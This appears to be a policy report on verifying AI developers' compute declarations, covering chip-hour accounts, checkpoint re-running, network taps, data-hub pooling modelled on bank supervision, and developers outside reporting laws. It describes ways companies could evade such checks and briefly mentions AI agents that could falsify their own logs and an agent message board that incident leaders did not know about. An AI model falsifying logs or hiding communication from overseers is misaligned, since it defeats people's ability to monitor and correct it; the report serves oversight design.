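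The authority can catch a company that hides a little computing each quarter by keeping a running total, but only if the measurement errors are independent. Four independent quarterly errors partly cancel out and combine to 21.6 million hours, so the missing 64 million hours amount to three standard deviations. If a meter always reads 5 per cent wrong, its error grows as fast as the missing hours, and the running total makes them no easier to detect. The authority should therefore recalibrate the meters between periods.

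### Accounts that balance because the work is padded

A dishonest company would declare all 216 million hours and exaggerate how many its legitimate work took, rather than leave 16 million blank. If its chips reached 40 per cent utilisation but it declared 37, it could finish work declared as taking 200 million hours in 185 million and have 15 million left over.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check how many hours the declared work needed. An authority can calculate the hours from the number of operations and the highest achievable utilisation, infer the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or compare power and network use with the patterns expected from such work. None of these is simple, because utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware. A company could also declare the same job twice or add calculations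 whose results it never uses. Baker and colleagues consider the unused calculations harder to detect than the duplicates.

Strict assumptions would hurt honest companies. If the authority assumes that everyone can reach 45 per cent utilisation, a company that reached only 40 per cent will have about 22 million of its 200 million hours unexplained, enough to set off the alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a company become more efficient. The company might accept, because its electricity bill would fall, but it may also have good reasons for low utilisation, such as replying quickly to users.

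Even perfectly run sites would cause false alarms. With 200 data centres and quarterly accounts, an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off about 18 times a year if every company were honest. An alarm set at three would go off about once a year, but a company could then divert 32 million hours of computing, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, before reaching the limit. It would be a mistake to treat either alarm as an accusation.

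### From a query to an inspection

The IAEA likewise says that an anomaly with its cameras or seals does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material, and that inspectors resolve it by verifying the material itself. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after some 25 years of operation. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, mostly by recalculating how much had gone into waste.

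An AI authority could start with cheap steps and go further only if the discrepancy remains:

| Step | What the authority does | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the developer and the provider separately for an explanation | Broken chips, late installation, a mistyped figure |
| Records | Requests job logs, repair records, invoices and meter data | A run booked to an affiliate |
| Interviews | Questions engineers and data-centre staff separately | A project missing from the declaration |
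| Inspection | Counts chips, tests meters and re-runs samples of the declared work | Removed chips, a faulty meter, work that never took place |

The query should require both companies to keep everything from the period, or the records may be gone by the time anyone asks for them. The IAEA has systems that match an operator's declarations with instrument data almost in real time, before an irreversible step such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. In AI, the irreversible step is deleting logs and saved copies of a model, and companies could be required to wait until the authority closes the account before deleting them.

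Interviews work best when they are routine. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, and that all visits last the same amount of time so that the employer can't tell who said more. Inspectors could show employees the declarations about their own work and ask whether they are accurate. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, so a false declaration about such a model would contradict what many people know, though a secret project might involve far fewer people.

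If an inspection doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues would allow more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, let the authority demand that clusters be switched off during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a company can't build up a large violation from many small ones. A pause could be very expensive for an innocent company, so the authority should need strong evidence or a refusal to cooperate before demanding one.

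### Re-running the declared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check a training run after it had ended. Chips would save snapshots of the model's weights at random times, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model). Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask which declared run each snapshot came from.

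The sample can be small. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days needs at least 3,800 H100s, even at peak speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of them will have saved at least one by the end. On a site with 100,000 chips, about 3.6 per cent then hold evidence, and the chance that a random sample of 63 misses all of them is

(1 − 0.036)^63 ≈ 0.10

So 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, give a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26, Shavit calculates that 60 a year are enough. (Snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold prove nothing, so the calculation applies to runs that reach twice the threshold.)

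To check a transcript, inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, repeat the training in between and compare the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order and round differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, but too large a tolerance would let a forged checkpoint through.

Researchers have already fooled early versions of this check. A developer could also join segments from different runs. If only one join in 1,000 segments is false, inspectors who re-run 50 segments have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment to catch false joins, and putting the training data in a random order, which makes forgery harder. Reinforcement learning is a problem because the model produces much of its data during training,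 so nobody can fix the order in advance.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Re-running a declared run can show that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this distinction:

| What the authority must establish | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Re-running sampled segments |
| Declared work followed the rules | Testing the model on secure chips |
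| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Chip-hour account; network monitoring |
| No hidden data centres exist | Tracking chips from the factory; intelligence; whistleblowers |

A violator will choose the easiest of the four to evade, so excellent checks on declared runs help little if the chip-hour account has a 5 per cent error.

Network monitoring could narrow that gap. Devices called taps would copy a sample of the traffic between servers, and inspectors would check whether the declared work could have produced it. A tap can't keep everything, because at 100 gigabytes per second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a paper from April 2026, presents its method as a source of raw evidence about how a cluster was used. The paper excludes hidden data centres from its scope and doesn't assess whether the declared work followed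 the rules.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slower link to the outside, which could carry text but not the volume of data exchanged in large-scale training. Inspectors could then verify the wiring and worry less about what the chips were doing. This seems more practical for chips that only run models for users than for a developer's research cluster.

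### What anyone has demonstrated

These checks are at very different stages of development. Counting chips and reading meters require no new science. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues found only limited experiments in re-running training, and no published test appears to have covered a frontier training run.

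Methods for re-running a finished model's answers are more developed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding differences between chips, so inspectors could demand an exact match. The result doesn't extend to training.

Two pilots were under way in 2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a system that uses network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing mechanisms on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat those mechanisms and will publish its failures as well as its successes. The article gives no results from either pilot. In an early Amodo test, wiping a rack's memory to remove anything undeclared apparently took about 24 hours and left more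 than 100 terabytes untouched.

The cluster in the example has 100,000 chips, and a rack holds only a few dozen. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about whether optical splitters can handle the traffic and whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time. For the next few years, an authority would have to rely mainly on meters, records, interviews and physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

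### Whether inspection exposes secrets

Developers will object that inspectors who see training data, code and weights could pass them to a rival or a foreign government. To address this, Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms they match the hashes, re-runs the samples and reports whether the checks succeeded. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes that inspectors examine random samples in isolated rooms, with separate, very simple devices controlling what information leaves.

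This would protect most secrets if it worked, but both sides have to trust the cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The inspectors need to know that the chips' reports are accurate, and the developer needs to know that no other information gets out. Taps create another risk, because inspectors can read the traffic only if it is unencrypted or the developer shares its keys. The objection is much weaker against the early steps, which should resolve most discrepancies, because a chip count and a meter reading reveal little about how a model works.

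### Incidents have no balance

Incidents have no opening stock. Nobody knows how many a company should have had in a quarter, so checking the totals cannot reveal that a declaration of "none" is false. The authority has to start from a trace, such as a victim's report, a log entry or something an employee said.

A victim's report can supply times, server addresses and account names, and the authority can ask every developer that was running agents at the time to search its logs for them. The developers' answers depend on those logs being complete and accurate. Where the law requires companies to preserve logs, it could also require them to send the authority a hash of each day's files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but it would let the authority tell whether anyone changed the files later. It wouldn't expose an agent that falsified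 its log before the company calculated the hash, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack could have done. A separate copy of the network traffic, recorded where the agents couldn't alter it, might expose the falsification.

Chip-hours can at least help show whether logs are missing. An authority can estimate how much computing the agents' transcripts required and compare it with what the test used. If the transcripts account for a much smaller share of the computing than is usual in similar tests, the authority should ask for the rest of the logs.

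Staff can say when someone first noticed a problem, so inspectors should question the on-call engineers and incident leaders separately and compare their answers with the dates on the company's form. At OpenAI, separate interviews could have revealed that the incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, but only if inspectors already had a reason to ask about it.

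## Pooling national reports: the example of bank supervision

An authority can follow up a discrepancy only if it sees both figures, but in AI a chip seller will often report to one government and the buyer to another. Bank supervisors had the same problem when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Each supervisor could ask its own banks what Lehman owed them, but nobody had a consistent picture of what the largest banks owed one another across borders.

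In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, called for better data. This led to the International Data Hub, which started in 2013 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks. According to the BIS, the hub compiles, stores and analyses confidential data on the lending, funding and balance sheets of large global banks.

### From the bank to the hub

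The hub mainly covers global systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the financial system in many countries. A committee of supervisors picks them from a review of the 75 largest banks, based on their size, their links to other institutions, their activity abroad, their complexity and how hard they would be to replace. Tissot and Bese Goksu's *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* explains that the hub's list differs slightly, because it omits banks from countries that have not joined and includes a few that matter mainly in their home countries. A monitoring system for AI could choose companies in the same way, by collecting a short form from many and full declarations from a few.

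The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate, developed the hub's templates in stages:

| Template | What each bank reports | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Its 50 largest credit exposures; its total claims by country and sector | March 2013 |
| Funding | Its largest providers of funding, both banks and non-banks | 2015 |
| Full balance sheet | Assets and liabilities by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | Planned for 2017; under way in all participating countries by 2021 |

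Supervisors could build on lists of banks' 20 largest exposures of each type, which a group of them had exchanged since late 2008. An exposure is what a bank could lose if the other party failed to pay.

Tracy (2016) describes in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation* how these data reach the hub in Basel. Each bank files with its home authority, which is responsible for the quality of the data and passes them on. The hub then sends standard reports, with the banks' names, to the participating authorities. By 2016, eleven jurisdictions had signed the agreement underlying this arrangement. Any other request for data needs the home authorities' written consent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a few similar institutions receive only aggregates, and only if all the home authorities agree.

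Little is public about how the hub deals with errors. The home authority is responsible for quality, so the hub presumably sends queries to that authority, which then asks the bank. The full balance sheet is a useful check because the bank has to record every asset and liability somewhere on it. Tracy notes that even the remainder that fits no category can prompt further investigation. The chip-hour account relies on the same principle, but a bank's total is more trustworthy because outside auditors have already examined it.

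### Two banks and one debt

The hub's most valuable feature for AI monitoring is that it holds both the lender's and the borrower's reports of many debts. Unlike a LIBOR estimate, which was only a bank's opinion, a loan is a contract, and the other party has a copy. Bank A's supervisor sees its claim on Bank B, and Bank B's supervisor sees the matching debt, but only someone with both reports can compare them.

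Suppose A has lent B $1 billion. It also owns bonds that B issued, with a face value of $2 billion, which now trade at 90 per cent of that. B owes it another $300 million on derivatives. In Tracy's outline, banks report exposures at market value but funding at face value. The two reports, in millions of dollars, would then be:

| | A's claims on B | B's funding from A |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
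| Bonds | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Derivatives | 300 | – |
| Total | 3,100 | 3,000 |

Both banks are honest, yet their totals differ by $100 million. If A then leaves out $100 million of the loan, both totals are 3,000, and an analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that nothing was wrong. The omission is obvious in the separate entries, where A reports a loan of 900 and B reports one of 1,000.

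Even separate entries can disagree for innocent reasons. Bonds are traded, so B may not know that A holds its bonds. Banks also name only their largest counterparties, so a loan to B could be among A's 50 largest exposures while A is too small a lender to appear on B's list. An AI body that wanted to match reports should therefore ask both sides for everything above the same amount instead of a "top 50" list.

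The public descriptions show that the hub holds both sides, but not whether its staff routinely match them. The hub is meant to find dangerous concentrations, such as many banks lending to the same borrower, and a small mismatch hardly matters for that purpose. In a monitoring system for AI, matching would have to be one of the main tasks.

### Pairs of reports in AI

Three pairs of organisations could play the part of the two banks:

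| Pair | What both can report | What a mismatch might mean | Where there is no second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller and buyer | Type, number and serial numbers of chips | Resale, smuggling or an undeclared data centre | Companies that design chips for their own use |
| Cloud provider and tenant | Chip-hours | Uncounted training | Companies with their own data centres |
| Developer and outside tester | Model version, test dates, incidents during the test | An omitted incident or an undeclared model | Anything outside the test |

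In a hypothetical case, an American seller reports shipping 12,000 chips to a Norwegian company, and the company declares 10,000. Neither country's authority has reason to doubt the figure it receives, but an analyst with both reports would notice that 2,000 chips are missing. The missing chips may have been at sea at the end of the quarter, in which case they should appear in the next declaration. If the Norwegian company says it resold them to a Swedish company, the Swedish company's declaration should include them.

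Matching reports would be easier for chips than for loans in one respect, because chips can have serial numbers, unlike the dollars in a loan, so the analyst can find out which 2,000 are missing. But a lender has a reason to report a debt that the borrower wants to hide, since the loan is an asset and leaving it out would make the lender look poorer. If a seller smuggles chips to a buyer, both have broken the law and both will leave the chips out of their reports. The international body would then need the manufacturer's records, since the manufacturer may not have been part of the deal.

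Pooling would help with incidents in another way, because governments could receive reports that another country's law requires but their own laws do not. If the EU had to send a hub reports like OpenAI's on the Hugging Face break-in, a definition as narrow as California's would matter less.

### What the hub achieved and how long it took

Tissot and Bese Goksu describe the hub as the first regular cross-border exchange of supervisors' data on individual institutions. The IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2022) reports that many of the banks now file regularly and that German authorities use the data to monitor systemic risk. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, mentioned studies of derivatives, collateral and mismatches between currencies in a speech at the hub's tenth anniversary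 (OCC, 2023). All these judgments come from people or organisations involved in the project, and outsiders cannot test them because the data are secret.

The work was slow even though it followed the worst financial crisis in decades and had the G20's explicit backing. The first data came more than three years after the G20's request, and about twelve years passed before every participating country had started to report full balance sheets. Before joining, the participants assessed one another's confidentiality rules, which differed a good deal, since much of the data by country and sector is public in the United States but not elsewhere. The reports could also identify borrowers that none of the participating authorities supervised. An AI hub would need the same negotiations, as well as national laws that permit sharing.

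Agreeing on common definitions also took effort. In *Banks Push Back On Regulatory Reporting*, Flanagan (2012) quotes Canadian banks warning against collecting "large volumes of data that lack adequate review and verification". Two years later the IIF (2014), a trade body for banks, asked for more time and trial submissions before the hub changed templates that were supposedly final. Accounting rules still differ. American banks, for example, can offset more of their derivatives against one another than banks that follow international standards can, so identical positions may look smaller in an American report.

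The most serious gap was China, home to the world's four largest banks. It was not taking part in the collection, according to IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2021). In its own assessment for the IMF and FSB a year later, China said that its central bank had several large banks fill in the template on a trial basis and would study whether to join. A government wary of an AI hub could likewise have its companies complete the common form at home before deciding whether to share the results.

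There appears to be no public evaluation of how the hub was used in the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, whose collapse that March started the panic, was not on the list of globally important banks, so the hub probably had no reports from it. Credit Suisse was on the list, but its final crisis took days, and the target for sending balance-sheet data to the hub was 50 days after the end of the quarter. When the Swiss authorities arranged its sale on 19 March, the hub's latest balance-sheet data would have described the bank at the end of December. The participants had also aimed for weekly data on debts between institutions, but Hsu's speech that October mentioned only monthly and quarterly data. In its summary of the lessons of 2023, the BIS asks supervisors to consider whether they need more frequent data. For AI, a quarterly exchange would be adequate for data on chips but too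 slow to warn other countries about an attack in progress.

The rules on access would also be too restrictive for monitoring AI. A body that received only aggregates could not match sellers with buyers. If it needed every government's approval for a special report, the government of a company under suspicion could block the request. The staff who do the matching would need data that names the sellers and buyers, and a standing right to query any mismatch. They could still give everyone else only totals.

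### Bank supervisors have more power and more staff

The hub can leave data quality to home authorities because they can check it. Banks need a licence, and supervisors can send examiners to compare a report with the bank's books. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a large model. Even with their powers, bank supervisors get imperfect data. According to a BIS progress report, most banks still needed significant work to fully meet supervisors' principles for combining and reporting risk data, and fragmented computer systems were one weakness.

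Banks also count in agreed units. A supervisor can convert euros into dollars at a published exchange rate, but there is no equivalent rate for converting a compute total calculated under California's rules into one calculated under the EU's. An AI hub should therefore begin with chips, which everyone can count in the same way.

The difference in resources is larger still. In 2023 the OCC had roughly 3,500 staff and spent more than $1 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing advanced models, reportedly has $10 million a year, less than 1 per cent of that. The centre might have more money per company, because the OCC supervises about a thousand banks and there are only a handful of frontier developers. But the OCC concentrates on the largest banks and keeps teams of examiners in them, while the centre also has to develop standards and has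 no general power to demand a developer's records.

Britain gave its AI Security Institute a much larger initial budget of £100 million, but the institute also depends on developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but it had only about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on other parts of AI policy.

Governments could pay for more examiners by charging the companies they supervise, as the OCC does. The danger is that regulators may compete for fee-paying companies by being lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. Countries that want to attract AI developers could compete in the same way, so an international agreement should set the fees and the minimum number of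 examiners.

Matching lists of serial numbers takes far fewer people than examining a company on site. A small authority could compare the lists by computer and send its few inspectors only where chips are missing.

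## Developers that no reporting law reaches

Matching serial numbers reveals missing chips only if the seller or the buyer reports to an authority. Some developers will report to nobody, and they fall into six groups:

| Developer | Why existing law misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Based in a country outside the system | A treaty binds only its members, and other countries can reach the company only through its business there | DeepSeek, which told Italy's data protection authority in 2025 that European law did not apply to it |
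| Military or intelligence project | The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot that Reuters reported on in 2024 |
| Below a revenue or compute line | Most duties in American state laws need 10^26 operations, and the heavier ones also need $500 million in revenue | Safe Superintelligence; DeepSeek's V3 |
| Uses its model only in-house | EU duties depend on putting a model on the market, Chinese ones on offering it to the public | OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model of July 2025 |
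| Trains over many sites or with volunteers | The law expects one company, or a group that someone can name | Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet |
| Moves abroad | A national authority loses its hold on the staff and records | Manus, which moved from China to Singapore in 2025 |

Governments are unlikely to give up the military exemption, but armed forces often adapt commercial models instead of training their own. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for American national security agencies, and ChatBIT's developers started from a Llama model that Meta had published. A register could therefore include the original training run but omit everything done to the model afterwards.

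Reporting laws leave a gap for models used only inside a company, mainly in Europe and China, since California requires large developers to summarise the risks of using their models internally. When OpenAI said in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, it added that it would not release anything that good at mathematics for many months. A company can use such a model to help build its successor long before any reporting duty tied to market release begins.

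Volunteers have so far trained only small models. Covenant-72B, completed in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took almost five times as much compute as the EU's lowest threshold, but only a twentieth of its higher one. INTELLECT-1, a similar project from late 2024, took about 6 × 10^22 floating-point operations. If such projects kept growing eightfold every 16 months, they would reach 10^26 in 2029, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The organisers could file a declaration for the whole run, but they might not know whose chips were used, because anyone with suitable chips could join Covenant-72B without permission.

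A developer could relocate to avoid a reporting duty. The makers of Manus, an AI agent, reportedly relocated to get American investment and chips, though there is no sign that they wanted to avoid such a duty. The American chip rule of November 2026 includes ownership checks meant to stop companies from escaping it "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. A reporting law could use the same checks, and keep a company liable for several years for models it trained before it left.

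### How much of the world's AI lies outside

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The United States had roughly 75 per cent of the clusters' combined performance, China 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. China's true share could be quite different, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose theirs. The figures also assign chips to the country where they are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

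Even an accurate share would be of little use in judging whether a country could train a large model. A developer could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with 32,500 H100 chips, which is less than half a per cent of the 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch AI estimated Nvidia had sold by October 2025. If a register located 95 per cent of those 6.8 million chips, the remaining 5 per cent could still carry out ten such runs at once.

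The gap between outsiders and the leaders is probably a better guide. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated an average gap of about three months for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

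Epoch's two figures are further apart than one might expect, since most leading Chinese models were open-weight and most leading open-weight models were Chinese. Such estimates depend on which models one compares and over what period, and they use test scores only from models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than estimated. It may be narrower if a Chinese company or the Chinese military has a secret model.

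### What Chinese developers file at home

Chinese developers are outside any Western reporting system, but they report to their own government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators apply this requirement to most chatbots. The administration counted 302 such services by the end of 2024, and local offices keep announcing new ones. Shanghai added two in September 2026, according to a headline in *China and the US held their first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

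The assessment is mostly about content. The technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, ranging from undermining the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. But according to guides by Chinese law firms, the application form also covers the model's architecture, the sources and size of its training data, and the computing resources used to train it. If so, the Chinese government holds something close to the training-run declaration that California, New York and Illinois don't require.

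The Chinese authorities publish the names of the services and their providers. An international body could use that list today to find Chinese models it doesn't know about. It would need Beijing's consent to get the filing forms, and Beijing is very unlikely to share a national champion's technical details. Beijing might agree to disclose less, such as the number of filed models above 10^25 FLOP.

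The filing system exists to control public services, so a company that trained a very large model for the army would have no reason to appear in it.

### The dialogue with the United States

The US and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

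After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence), and the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions reports from companies.

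On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this agreement.

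The next round of the China–US AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*China–US AI dialogue to begin*). Three days earlier, Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*China–US AI dialogue: what should come next?*). That would be a good topic for anyone who wants a monitoring system, because a shared list of pre-release duties could include a shared reporting form.

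The incident channel could be useful sooner, but each government can only pass on what it knows. China may have more to send, since its network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while American companies report to federal agencies voluntarily. The published terms don't oblige either side to send a warning. A lack of warnings could mean that no incident occurred, that nobody reported one to the government, or that the government didn't pass the report on.

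### Market access

A government can also put pressure on foreign developers without their home country's agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Before doing so, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the provider doesn't meet its obligations, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

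Developers of freely licensed open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold don't need a representative and are exempt from most of the documentation duties. A model like DeepSeek's V3 could therefore be available across Europe with very little on file about it.

The threat of exclusion from a market has limited force. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The model's parameters stayed online, so Italians could still download the model or use it through another company's service. A developer may also prefer to stay away, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU its new Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Exclusion puts the most pressure on companies that earn money from European customers, and none on armies or laboratories that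 sell nothing.

### Chips in exchange for declarations

Developers without customers still need chips to train large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would track chips from the factory to their users. It would be built around the few points in the supply chain where a rule can affect everyone, such as chip fabrication. The registry would be part of a "pause button" that could stop training above a set amount of compute. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. A registry would be useful without the button, and states that fear the button would be more likely to join if it were left out.

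American export policy already puts conditions on chip sales, but the November rule aims to keep computing power from Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's goal of undermining those companies' ability to train advanced models. A government that refuses a licence learns nothing about what the customer does next. It could instead grant the licence on condition that the buyer declares its chips and large training runs, and stop further deliveries if the declarations are false. For each chip, Washington would have to choose between blocking the sale to slow Chinese developers down and allowing it in order to find out what they are doing.

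The November rule doesn't cover the renting of chips in American data centres. A Chinese company that rented chips this way would be easier to monitor than one that bought Chinese chips, because the data centre provider would be under American law.

China's own chip industry limits what this kind of pressure can achieve. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, but TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying there has been "a paucity of orders" while China builds its own chips. He also thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, access to American chips should still have some value to Chinese developers, though their government may not let them accept the conditions. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.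 He could ask for declarations in return.

Chip sellers may also face risks for checking their customers. Sky News Arabia's *China responds to Washington's warning to its companies* reports that American agencies warned that companies could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations if they comply with US export controls, and that companies also face risks for verifying their supply chains. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country. If the warning is accurate, a seller might have to choose between breaking American law by not checking a customer and risking penalties in China by checking.

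### Trade limits in older treaties

Two treaties, one environmental and one on arms control, went further and restricted trade with states that stayed out. Under the Montreal Protocol, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. But members could still trade with a non-member that met the same limits and submitted data to prove it.

Every state in the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to its limits on trade with non-members, since a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. But in 1990 the members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had held out for such help, and joined in 1991 and 1992. Substitutes were also becoming cheaper, so nobody can say how many countries would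 have joined because of the trade limits alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned trade with non-members in thiodiglycol and similar chemicals since April 2000. The threat of this ban may have had its greatest effect on the United States. American chemical companies warned in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify. The convention now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out despite more than 25 years of restrictions, probably because they see joining as a matter of security rather than trade.

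Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. For more than a decade, the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Pressure can get a state to join a treaty, but inspectors still have to find what its declaration omits.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal exception and let companies in non-member states buy chips if they filed the same declarations as companies in member states. The United States would have to take part, since its companies design most advanced chips. Trade limits would do little about open-weight models, because downloads don't pass through customs.

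### Is a partial register worth having?

People who favour starting without China, or without any country's armed forces, can point to the industry's concentration. One country has most of the known computing capacity, and one manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips. The developers identified in the 2026 incidents described earlier were all American, so a register of perhaps ten companies would have covered them. If other developers follow several months behind, everyone could also learn from a fault in a leading model what the next open-weight models may do.

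One objection is that the same few companies would fill in more forms while everyone else filed nothing. The six that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September already have to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Most of them also have duties under state and EU law. The complaint about paperwork is fairly weak for companies with billions in revenue, especially if one common form could replace several. The developers who don't report are a more serious concern, because better training methods keep reducing the compute a capable model needs, and a government might take a register without alarms as proof that nothing dangerous is happening anywhere.

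Three kinds of evidence would help settle this. One is how the lag compares with the time it takes to act on a warning. With a lag of seven months, a register helps if software companies need three months to fix the weakness it reveals, but it is of little use if the remedy is a new law that takes two years.

It is also unclear who causes the incidents. The known cases came from American companies, but perhaps only because people looked there. If victims could identify the model behind an attack, researchers could count how many attacks involved models from outside the register or modified open-weight models. If most of the serious attacks in 2027 turn out to involve such models, the register will be monitoring the wrong companies.

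The third question is whether developers leave. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers could compare where companies put new headquarters and data centres before and after that date, and whether more models stay in-house or just below 10^26 operations. They would have to allow for cheap electricity and export rules, which also influence where developers go. If hardly anyone has moved after two or three years, the fear that reporting drives developers away will look exaggerated.
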